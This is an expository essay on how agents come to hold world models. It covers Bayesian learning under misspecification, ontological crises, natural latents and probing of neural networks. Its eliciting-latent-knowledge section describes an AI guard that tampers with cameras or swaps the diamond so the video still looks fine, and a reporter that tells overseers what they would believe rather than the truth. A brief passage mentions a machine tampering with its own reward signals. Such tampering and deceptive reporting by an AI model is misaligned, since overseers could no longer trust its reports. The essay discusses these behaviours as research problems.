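Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, also derive an agent's beliefs and preferences from its choices. Savage requires the choices to be consistent, but they don't have to be successful. Richens and colleagues object that we may be able to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random and may have learned nothing.

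### The lamp and the till

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model. Such a model represents what causes what, not just what tends to happen together.

Suppose a robot works in a shop where a lamp comes on at the same moment the till unlocks. Either the lock switches on the lamp, or the lamp's circuit releases the lock. As long as nobody touches the wiring, the robot can pursue any goal there without knowing which, because the lamp and the lock always change together. But if an electrician disconnects the lamp, the robot needs to know, because the till will still open in the first case and stay locked in the second.

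Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. The probabilities in their 2025 theorem contain some causal information, since they describe what follows each of the agent's actions, but they do not determine how two things that change in the same step affect each other.

### What a tide table contains

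You can work out the phases of the moon from a tide table, because the highest tides come around new and full moon. But a captain who uses the table to decide when to leave harbour need not think about the moon. Similarly, Richens and colleagues say they have proved that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. On Shea's account, a correspondence between an agent and its world counts as a representation only if it helps explain how the agent succeeds. The theorem does not show that the model encoded in the policy meets this condition.

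Cifuentes's formula for the number of goals implies that even the experiment's tiny environment has more than 2^(2³⁰⁰) goals of depth three. Written in binary, that number would have more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent that could achieve all these goals couldn't in practice store a list of what to do for each one. It would have to work that out from something much more compact, and a model is the obvious candidate. This argument about storage space is not part of the theorem. The proof uses only a small fraction of the possible goals, and an agent that was good at only those might manage with a list.

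### When the model does not fit

A complete model of the experiment's environment takes about 400 numbers, since there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with up to five outcomes whose probabilities sum to one. A world of twelve yes-or-no facts, with the same number of actions and outcomes, takes about 82,000 numbers, and one with 32 facts takes 86 billion. A short rule might generate them all, as in the Game of Life. If there is no such rule, an agent with a small memory cannot store them, and the theorem then implies that it cannot perform close to optimally on every long goal.

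In a big world, then, the theorem shows a limit on what agents can do and does not show that they have accurate models. Richens and colleagues accept this, saying that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where nobody can learn such a model, they expect agents will need to keep learning as they act.

The proof still applies to small parts of a big world, because it recovers each probability from goals about that one event. A robot that reliably chooses correctly between red and blue must know how often the door opens, even if all it knows about the rest of the building is how to get back to the door.

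Even this requires events that the robot can repeat under the same conditions, such as pushing a door but not breaking a particular vase. The theorem also assumes that the agent's goals are defined in terms of the world's true states. An agent in a big world has to group states, and outcomes within a group may not have fixed probabilities. Suppose the door opens on 60% of pushes in dry weather and 10% in wet weather, and the weather is wet 60% of the time. A robot that ignores the weather will correctly learn that the door opens on 30% of pushes overall. But if it bets on a wet day that the door will open more than ten times in fifty pushes, it will lose about 99 times in 100.

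## What happens when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses?

The robot that bets on a sticking door without considering the weather uses a simplified picture of its world. People do the same whenever they make a decision. In *Savage's Omelet*, Jeffrey quotes an example from Leonard Savage in which you are finishing an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl and a sixth lies beside it. You can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The obvious analysis considers only whether the egg is good or rotten, and ignores how fresh it is and who will eat the omelette.

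Savage called such a simplified decision problem a *small world*. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he argued that a consistent person acts as if she gave every state a probability and every outcome a value, called its utility, and chose the act with the highest average utility. But Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply this theory outside small worlds, according to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). In a small world, you can work out in advance how you would respond to anything you might learn, but in a large world you have to leave some of those decisions until they arise.

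### Jones and the convertible

Savage also asked when a small world is good enough to rely on. His character Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible, or keep his thousand dollars. In the small world, these choices have three definite outcomes. But the convertible is worth more to Jones if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and neither car is worth buying if he will soon have large medical bills. Each outcome in the small world is therefore a gamble in what Savage called the *grand world*, which includes everything Jones is uncertain about.

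This can distort probabilities. Suppose a hot summer and a wet summer are equally likely, and the convertible would be worth 3 to Jones in a hot summer and 1 in a wet one. A ticket that wins him the car if the summer is hot is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5. A ticket that wins it unless the top card of a shuffled pack is a heart is worth ¾ × 2 = 1.5, since the car is worth 2 on average. Jones is indifferent between the tickets, so Savage's method of inferring probabilities from choices gives a hot summer a probability of ¾ instead of ½.

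As long as the car is the only prize, Jones's choices are consistent, and nothing in the small world reveals the mistake. If he then uses the figure of ¾ to order ice cream for a shop, he will order too much. Savage proved that the utilities in a consistent small world always agree with those in the grand world, but the probabilities may not. He thought this was unlikely to mislead people, but he could not find a practical test for it that avoided taking the grand world too seriously, and he called this "ground for caution".

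Savage was most confident about lotteries, because the number on a ticket normally has no effect on the rest of a person's life. A Japanese commentary on the passage, 園 (2000), in *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)*, stresses that even well-founded confidence that a small world fits is not a logical guarantee. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* similarly concludes that Savage's axioms do not imply that maximizing expected utility in a small world is best unless the gambles in different small worlds are independent. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concludes that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy. It compares a decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may be good or bad.

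### Lists that leave out the truth

Jones's summers cover every case he needs to consider, but a learner can start with hypotheses that are all false. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero. If the true hypothesis starts at zero or isn't on the list, no amount of evidence can raise its probability.

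An agent like Emmy, who has no room for even one fully detailed hypothesis about her world, cannot assume that the truth is among her hypotheses. Where other agents are involved, the assumption may even be self-contradictory. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. If both players could predict each other's next move and chose the move that beats it, each would have to beat the other.

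### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a learner watches someone flip a fair coin, but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.3 and that it is 0.6. The learner starts with even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, since 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 0.6 are (8/7)⁵⁰, or about 794 to 1.

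Luck still matters at this stage. With 45 heads, the odds in favour of 0.6 are only 1.5 to 1, and there is a 14% chance of getting few enough heads to put 0.3 ahead. But after 1,000 flips with 500 heads, they are about 10²⁹ to 1, so the learner is practically certain of something false.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, a learner's beliefs end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even if all of them are wrong. These are the hypotheses on the list with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. If the true probability of each observation *x* is *p*(*x*) and a hypothesis gives it *q*(*x*), the divergence is

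D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)).

This divergence measures how much worse the hypothesis predicts than the truth does, on average, in bits per observation. It is zero if the two always agree. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.126 bits for the 0.3 hypothesis and 0.029 bits for the 0.6 hypothesis. The difference is 0.096 bits per flip, or about 9.6 bits over 100 flips, and 2⁹·⁶ is close to the 794 we got by multiplying. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to much richer sets of hypotheses and studied how fast beliefs concentrate.

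Berk showed that beliefs need not converge when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only 0.3 and 0.7 as the probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. The odds therefore depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails, and this lead follows a random walk. After 100 flips, heads or tails will typically be ahead by about 10, which gives odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. After 10,000 flips, there is about a 96% chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of one of its two false hypotheses. But the hypothesis it favours is certain to keep changing forever.

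The learner still predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis. Suppose we score each prediction by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. A learner that starts with two hypotheses at even odds never does more than one bit worse in total than the better of them, however long it runs. This holds even if neither hypothesis is true. MIRI warns that few other guarantees hold without realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. The learner's probabilities may not match actual frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may fail to work out what causes what.

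### Betting on the closest hypothesis

The hypothesis closest to the truth may be the wrong one to act on. Suppose someone sells tickets for 55p that pay £1 if the next flip of a fair coin is heads. A learner convinced that the chance of heads is 0.6 expects to make 5p on each ticket, but loses 5p on average. After 1,000 flips it has lost about £50 and is more certain that the tickets are a bargain. If it had believed 0.3, which is further from the truth, it would not have bought any. But if the tickets cost 45p, the learner would be right to buy them, and believing 0.3 would make it miss a profit.

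Divergence averages over everything the agent observes, but a decision may depend on a rare event. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a house floods on one day in 1,000, independently of the rain. Hypothesis A is correct about rain but predicts floods on only one day in 10,000, while hypothesis B predicts rain on 60% of days and is correct about floods. A's divergence is 0.002 bits a day and B's is 0.03. After a year in which it rains on half the days and never floods, the odds favour A by more than 2,000 to 1. But flood insurance that costs £1 a day and pays £2,000 for a flood is worth buying, and only an agent that believes B will buy it.

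### Overconfident curves

Berk's theorem has conditions, and familiar statistical methods can violate them. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen tested Bayesian regression, which fits a formula to noisy data. The standard model assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, but in their data it varied from place to place. As they added data, probability shifted to models with more and more terms. One would normally expect more data to cure this kind of overfitting.

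A Bayesian learner can be rewarded for good predictions while its belief is spread over bad hypotheses, because it predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, and the average may be better than any of them. For example, suppose a learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a fair coin, one that the probability of heads is 0.3 and the other that it is 0.7. It predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is exactly right, although both hypotheses are wrong.

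Their remedy uses a learning rate, η. The learner raises the probability each hypothesis gave the data to the power η before multiplying. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. With η = ½, the 100 coin flips would give odds of √794 to 1, or about 28 to 1. But when the list does contain the truth, a learner with η = ½ needs twice as much evidence to reach the same confidence. A lower rate would also only delay the coin learner's mistake, since 0.6 is still the better of its two hypotheses.

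Statisticians have proposed many other repairs, and *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites several. Some replace Kullback–Leibler divergence with another measure of how badly a hypothesis fits. Another, called coarsening, requires only that the hypothesis could have produced data close to what the learner observed.

### A stallholder who can't settle on a price

Many agents affect their own evidence, unlike the learner, whose beliefs don't change how the coin lands. Suppose a stallholder can charge £2 or £3 for a slice of cake. She has two hypotheses about how many customers will buy one, and both are wrong.

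| | Buy at £2 | Buy at £3 | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 80% | 30% | £2 |
| Hypothesis B | 60% | 50% | £3 |
| Truth | 60% | 30% | £2 |

While she charges £2, 60% of customers buy, exactly as B predicts, so she becomes more confident of B and raises the price to £3. Then 30% buy, exactly as A predicts, so she goes back to £2. She keeps switching between the two prices and never settles on one. In the long run she charges £2 to about 44% of customers and takes £1.03 per customer on average, when she could take £1.20 by always charging £2.

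Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo generalized Berk's result to cases like this in 2016. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the agent acts optimally given her beliefs, and she believes only in hypotheses that are closest to the truth on the evidence her actions produce. A stable equilibrium can still be bad for the agent. If the true chance of a sale were 80% at £2 and 30% at £3, a stallholder who believed the chances were 40% and 30% would charge £3 forever, because her sales at that price would match her belief. The equilibrium only describes agents whose behaviour settles down, so *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies learners whose actions may never converge.

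### Preparing for the worst nearby model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent borrowed a remedy from control engineering. An agent keeps its best model but chooses the action with the best worst-case result across all models within a certain divergence of it. Suppose the coin learner's best model is 0.6 and it guards against every model within 0.03 bits. The worst of these gives heads a probability just under 0.5, so the learner correctly rejects the 55p ticket and correctly accepts the 45p one.

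The distance is hard to choose. At 0.1 bits, the worst model gives heads a probability of about 0.415, and the learner rejects both tickets. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the learner would lose an average of 5p for every 55p ticket it refused, even with the smaller distance. The method also protects only against models near the best one, so it helps little when the best model is badly wrong.

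In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over possible courses of events, rather than a single distribution as in ordinary Bayesianism. This lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set.

For example, a commuter might know that the 8.00 bus is always on time and have no idea about the 8.15. An ordinary Bayesian would need hypotheses about the 8.15, and might become certain of a false one. An infra-Bayesian needs only the hypothesis about the 8.00, which is true however complicated the 8.15's delays are. This weakens the realizability assumption considerably, since some hypothesis on the list has to be true in what it covers, but none has to be complete. The drawback is that she plans for the worst case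 her hypothesis allows, so the more it leaves open, the weaker the guarantee on how well she will do. She takes the 8.00 because the 8.15 might be late every day, and if the 8.15 is never late, she gets up fifteen minutes earlier than she needed to.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids disasters its makers have not thought of. The agent's world models are hypotheses about how its actions affect what it observes and how much reward it gets. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward among them. It lets a mentor, such as a person, choose the action when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst-case reward of zero.

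The proof that this works relies on hypotheses in which an untried action makes all later rewards zero. Suppose the agent has never drained a certain reservoir. Its list includes a model that is identical to the true one until the agent drains the reservoir, after which all rewards are zero forever. No observation before then can change this model's probability relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the agent always takes this model into account and gives draining the reservoir a worst-case value of zero, so it either does something else or asks the mentor.

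The same reasoning applies to any event that the agent's models are complex enough to detect, even if nobody could describe it in advance. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the starting probability of the model in which that event ends all rewards. Cohen and Hutter also prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask for help.

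A cautious agent may need an extreme value of β. If *w* is one in 100,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires the agent to consider models covering 99.99999% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter point out that long training under the mentor could greatly relax this requirement. The agent also avoids good events that have never happened before. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

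Despite its title, the paper assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless because the hypotheses could include every computable world. But no limited agent could store or search that many hypotheses, and Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Adding an egg that might be boiled

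An agent can also find out that its list is wrong without knowing what is missing. Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, but the coin learner could test its favourite directly against the data. If the chance of heads were 0.6, the probability of getting 500 heads or fewer in 1,000 flips would be less than one in a billion. A sensible learner that saw such a result would stop trusting its list, even though Bayes' rule overwhelmingly favours 0.6 over the other hypotheses on it.

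The agent then has to think of a new hypothesis. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for updating its probabilities afterwards, called *reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. The rule does not determine what probability to give the new one. Suppose you thought an egg was 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be rotten, and then realize that someone may have boiled it. If you give this a probability of 5%, the probability that the egg is good falls to 85.5% and the probability that it is rotten falls to 9.5%, which is still a ratio of nine to one.

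Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change the old ratios too. Suppose you think the egg is probably rotten because the kitchen smells of sulphur, and then it occurs to you that the drain may be blocked. You have learned nothing new about the egg, but you should now be less confident that it is rotten. Binmore similarly argues that in a large world, someone who could not work out every implication in advance would be foolish not to think again after a surprise, and that her new opinions need not follow from her old ones by any fixed rule.

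An agent can also set aside some probability for things it has not thought of. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) describes learning models that allow for changes in their concepts. An early rule of this kind, from the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + *t* + 1) to seeing something new after *n* observations of *t* kinds. A birdwatcher who has seen 97 birds of two species would therefore put the chance that the next is of a third species at 1%. But she can't tell what the new bird will look like, so she can use the 1% for little more than leaving room in her records for another species.

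If the notebook is full, she has to cross something out. An agent with a full memory also has to discard something. If it discards whatever is unlikely, as Leung's learner often does, it may discard the possibility of a flood, unless it remembers how much damage a flood would do.

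## What becomes of a goal when the picture of the world changes?

A birdwatcher who sees a new species can add it to her notebook and carry on. But suppose her goal is to see one particular species, and geneticists then discover that it is two species that look alike. Although she has learned more about birds, her goal is now unclear, because she no longer knows what would count as achieving it.

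Every goal depends on an *ontology*, the kinds of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world. An agent can learn a new ontology without learning what to do about a goal that depended on the old one. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. One of its examples is a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it is not obvious what it should try to do.

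### Mass and jade

A scientific term can lose its clear meaning in the same way. Newton thought each body had one mass, but Einstein's theory has two quantities in its place. *Proper mass* stays the same however fast a body moves, while *relativistic mass* grows with speed. At 60% of the speed of light, a body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

Thomas Kuhn held that such words change their meaning so much that Newton's laws do not really follow from Einstein's. *Meaning spaces* quotes him as calling the usual derivation "spurious". In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field took the milder view that Newton's "mass" *partially denoted* both quantities, and that nothing about Newton's use of the word settled which he meant. A sentence containing "mass" is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both,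 and neither true nor false otherwise.

| Newtonian claim | If "mass" is proper mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sun has more mass than the earth | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False | Neither |
| Both of the previous two claims hold | False | False | False |

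An engineer who wants to reduce a satellite's mass can ignore the distinction between relativistic and proper mass, since at orbital speed they differ by less than one part in a billion. The designer of a particle accelerator has to account for it, because a proton's relativistic mass there may be thousands of times its proper mass. Papineau (1996) argues that definitions of theoretical terms are always somewhat imprecise, and that scientists need to refine them only in the special cases where the imprecision leaves reference unsettled.

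The word "jade" turned out to cover two minerals. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *Jade by any other name*, the geologist A. G. Werner described the traditional Chinese carving material in 1780 and called it nephrite. In 1863 the chemist Augustin Damour analysed a carving in a somewhat harder stone, found that it was a different substance, and named it jadeite. People went on using "jade" for both, though one might expect them to have decided that jadeite was not jade if the word had worked as Putnam thought "water" did on Twin Earth.

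Philosophers disagree about why. Joseph LaPorte thinks the word's meaning had left this point open, so people could decide either way. Françoise Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind* (2018), argues that this explanation does not solve the puzzle and that scientific and everyday kinds are different.

Whoever is right about the word, a collector in 1863 who wanted jade still had to decide whether to want jadeite. If she liked hard green stones that take a polish, either mineral would do. If she wanted what Chinese carvers had traditionally used, she needed nephrite. She could learn from the chemistry what her choices were, but to choose between them she had to consider why she had wanted jade.

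### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc looked for a procedure to make such decisions automatically. In his example, a robot believes it is in a corridor with four places, A, B, C and D. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into an end wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function gives D a value of 1 and the other places 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places, 1 to 5.

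The procedure translates each new place into a set of probabilities over the old ones. A new place's value is the average of the old places' values, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if the robot translated place 3 as half B and half C, place 3's value would be the average of B's and C's values.

To choose the translation, the procedure also needs one that goes back from old places to new. It then tests the pair as follows.

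1. Start at a new place and translate it into the old model.
2. Make a move in the old model.
3. Translate the result back, and compare it with where the move really leads in the new model.
4. Do the same in the other direction, starting from an old place.
5. Check that the two models also agree about what the robot would see.

The procedure measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence and looks for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

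No pair is perfect, because crossing the new corridor takes four moves and crossing the old one takes three. The best pair de Blanc's program found translates 1 as A, 2 as B, 4 as C and 5 as D. Place 3 becomes B with probability 0.503 and C with probability 0.496. Moving right from place 2 takes the robot to place 3. But translating place 2 to B, moving right to C and translating back gives place 4 a 72% chance and place 3 a 28% chance. The translation still matches the ends of the corridors correctly, so place 5 is worth 1 and the others nothing, and the robot goes to the right end as it should.

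The answer is less convincing if the robot's goal was to stand at C. The translation then makes place 4 worth 1 and place 3 worth about a half, so the robot goes to place 4. Like C, place 4 is one step from the right end. But C was also two steps from the left end, and so is place 3. If the robot's designer chose C because there was a socket two steps from the left-hand door, the robot will go to the wrong place.

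Some of the procedure's answers are arbitrary. The corridor is symmetrical, so a translation that made place 3 lean slightly towards C would score as well as the one that leans towards B. If B was worth 1, C was worth −1 and the ends were worth 0, the choice between these translations would determine whether the robot counted place 3 as slightly better or slightly worse than the ends. De Blanc's program also settled on different translations when it started from different random values, and he kept the best of ten runs.

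A worse problem comes from de Blanc's requirement that only the structure of the two models should matter, not the labels on their states. Suppose a robot guards a painting, and its model has separate states for the original and a perfect copy, although the robot can't tell them apart by anything it does or sees. A translation that swapped the two would score as well as one that didn't, so a robot that valued the original could end up valuing the copy.

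De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. He also considered defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since its senses stay the same when its ontology changes. He rejected this because people want a machine to change something in the world, and a machine whose only goal was to receive certain signals might tamper with whatever produced them.

Another option is to make the goal a permanent part of the model. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that revises its causal beliefs by acting and observing the results. Its utility is one of the variables in its model, so it can change its mind about what raises utility without having to translate its goal. But this only postpones the need for translation if utility stands for something like jade, which the agent may later find to be two different things.

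### Wanting what one cannot see

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses but nobody observes directly, such as the chance that a coin lands heads. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth pointed out that people mostly value things that appear as latent variables in their own models. They infer trees, cars and other people's happiness from what they see and hear, and they want these things to actually be a certain way. A woman whose brother disappeared years ago may want him to be living happily somewhere. She does not just want to believe that he is, and she may never find out.

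Suppose a machine wants to help a woman who cares about her brother's happiness, but its model of the world is very different from hers. It has to find out what, if anything, in its own model corresponds to his happiness. Watching what she does won't be enough, because if she can do nothing for him, her choices won't show how much she cares. Asking her to rank pictures of possible worlds has another flaw, because she can only judge what the pictures show. In Wentworth's example, some of the worlds contain a genocide, and the person ranking them marks down the ones where it is visible. The machine learns that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

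The machine can use the person's model, but then it inherits the person's mistakes. If it uses its own model, that model may not contain the things the person cares about. Wentworth thinks this problem can be solved for some things and not others. Even an alien could notice that trees recur all over the earth and that you can learn about the rest by examining one. But some people care about the happiness of ghosts, and their concept of a ghost probably doesn't correspond to anything.

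### The diamond in the vault

Even when a machine's model contains what a person cares about, the person may have trouble getting the machine to report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out the plan whose predicted video people like best. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. The video still looks fine, but the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict the video correctly.

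The owner wants to ask, "Is the diamond still there?" So she trains another part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the predictor's internal workings. She trains it on simple cases where people can be confident of the right answer, and hopes it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* works out what the predictor's model implies in human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks only of places such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator would then find the point where the diamond is and report which of those places contains it. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

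The two reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, which includes every case in the training data. If people made a few mistakes in labeling that data, the human simulator would fit it better than the direct translator, because it would reproduce the mistakes. But if a thief leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

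Extra cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find ways to fool those too. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of better training methods and, for each one, constructed a case in which it would fail. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, all of these cases rely on a mismatch between the predictor's ontology and the human's. The cases show that the methods could fail but don't establish that they usually would.

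*Core assumptions of ELK* argues that the problem is solvable only if the diamond is a natural concept for the predictor as well as for people. Otherwise, the predictor's model might contain nothing that makes reporting where the diamond is more natural than reporting where a person would think it is.

### Monday's flips and Tuesday's flips

We have some reason to expect different minds to share concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a fairly short list of things a word might mean, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains some form of the first agent's concept, even without knowing how the other agent thinks.

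Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One lands heads 30% of the time and the other 60%. Someone picks a coin and flips it once on Monday and once on Tuesday. Alice's model has a latent variable for the kind of coin. Bob has never thought of kinds of coin. He believes that heads has a 45% chance on Monday, and on Tuesday a 50% chance if Monday's flip was heads and about a 41% chance if it was tails. Bob's predictions are the same as Alice's, but nobody could work out the kind of coin from his model. If Alice wants to collect the 60% coins, Bob won't understand what she wants.

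Now suppose the person flips the coin 500 times each day. Bob can still predict Tuesday's flips from Monday's without thinking about kinds of coin. But Monday's flips almost certainly reveal which kind it is, because a 60% coin will almost always land heads more than 225 times, while a 30% coin almost never will. So Bob's model contains Alice's concept, even if he has no word for it.

The general result is about two observable things, such as Monday's flips and Tuesday's. It assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about them, and that each agent's latent variable explains everything the two things have in common. Wentworth and Lorell call this second condition *mediation*. For instance, once you know the kind of coin, Monday's flips don't help you predict Tuesday's. Alice's variable also satisfies *redundancy* if either observable thing alone determines it, as either day's 500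 flips determine the kind of coin. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The theorem is that Alice can be sure of working out her variable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof starts from what the two days' flips share. If Monday's flips and Tuesday's flips each reveal the kind of coin, then the kind is something they have in common, so any variable that explains all they have in common must also reveal it. Conversely, Bob can always use either day's flips as his variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable can be worked out from either day's flips alone. The conditions need to hold only approximately, which matters because even 500 flips could in principle mislead.

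This helps de Blanc's machine. You can tell a gas's temperature from either of two well-separated parts, and once you know it, the details of one part tell you almost nothing about the other. So temperature is approximately a natural latent. If the machine's quantum model makes the same predictions about the two parts and explains what they have in common, it must contain temperature in some form. The theorem doesn't show where, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

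The assumption of equal predictions often fails, because people usually replace a theory when a new one predicts better. Einstein's theory and Newton's give nearly the same predictions for slow bodies but different ones for fast bodies, so the result lets a Newtonian keep their concepts only at low speeds. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes a similar restriction for physics, judging whether a term refers by whether its referent can be specified within the range where the theory is accurate.

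Natural latents also do not always exist. The missing brother's happiness may leave traces only where he lives, so his sister and the machine may not have two observations that each reveal it. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the thief may be the only evidence that the diamond is gone. The machine might still have the right concept in such cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

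### A ghost in the radiator

Some goals may have no counterpart in the new picture of the world. Kuhn argued that some statements of an older theory cannot be expressed in any language adequate for its successor. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (Schurz 2011) gives reason for more optimism. It relies on a theorem that if an old theory and a new one both succeed in the same domain, then under certain natural conditions the terms behind the old theory's success correspond to terms in the new one. One of its examples is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released. Their "losing phlogiston" corresponds roughly to our "combining with oxygen".

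A chemist who wanted to stop iron from losing its phlogiston therefore still has a goal, which is to keep the iron from rusting, but one who wanted a jar of pure phlogiston does not. Schurz's theorem shows that whatever made a theory successful is preserved, but people's goals can depend on the rest of the theory.

De Blanc's procedure can translate a goal into a new model even when the thing the goal was about turns out not to exist. Suppose a household robot explains knocking in the night by a ghost. In its model, the ghost knocks when it is upset, and opening a valve on the radiator calms it. The robot's goal is to keep the ghost happy. It then learns that there is no ghost and that air in the pipes makes the noise. The two models have the same structure, so the procedure finds a perfect translation, in which "the ghost is happy" becomes "there is no air in the pipes". The robot goes on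 opening the valve. That is the right result if its owner only wanted a quiet night, but not if she believed the ghost was her dead grandmother and wanted to comfort her.

*Ontological crisis* gives the loss of religious faith as a human example. A person's aims may suddenly seem obsolete or even senseless, and the person has to rebuild them to fit a new view of the world. Someone who used to pray for a sick friend might start visiting instead if they cared about the friend's recovery or company, but visiting could not replace the prayer if its purpose was to do God's will.

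## How accurate are the world models inside AI systems?

A machine can guard a diamond only if something inside it corresponds to the diamond. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. Nobody writes a model of the world into them, so researchers have to find out after training what a network has learned.

Suppose we train a network to predict a lift's next movement in a five-storey building from its earlier movements, such as "up, up, down". The lift always starts on floor 1. The network might encode the lift's current floor, so that after "up, up, down" you could tell from its internal activity that the lift is on floor 2. It might also encode how each movement changes the floor, for example that "up" adds one. But it might not use this information to make its predictions. It could encode the floor and still predict "down" only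 because "down" often follows "up".

People who say that a network has a world model may mean any of these things, and most experiments test only some of them.

### An Othello board that nobody described

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The network received only lists of moves, with no description of the board, but after training, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

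The researchers looked for the board using a *probe*, a small program trained to work out a fact from a network's activity. The probe got the contents of 1.7% of squares wrong. A probe trained the same way on an untrained network got 26.2% wrong, so the first probe's accuracy did not come from the probe alone.

They then tested whether the network used its representation of the board. They altered the network's activity until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Compared with the legal moves on that board, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the alteration and 0.1 with it. The network therefore encoded the current state and used it to predict legal moves.

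In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. They measured accuracy by *R²*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored about 0.91 for places around the world and about 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but much lower for places within New York City.

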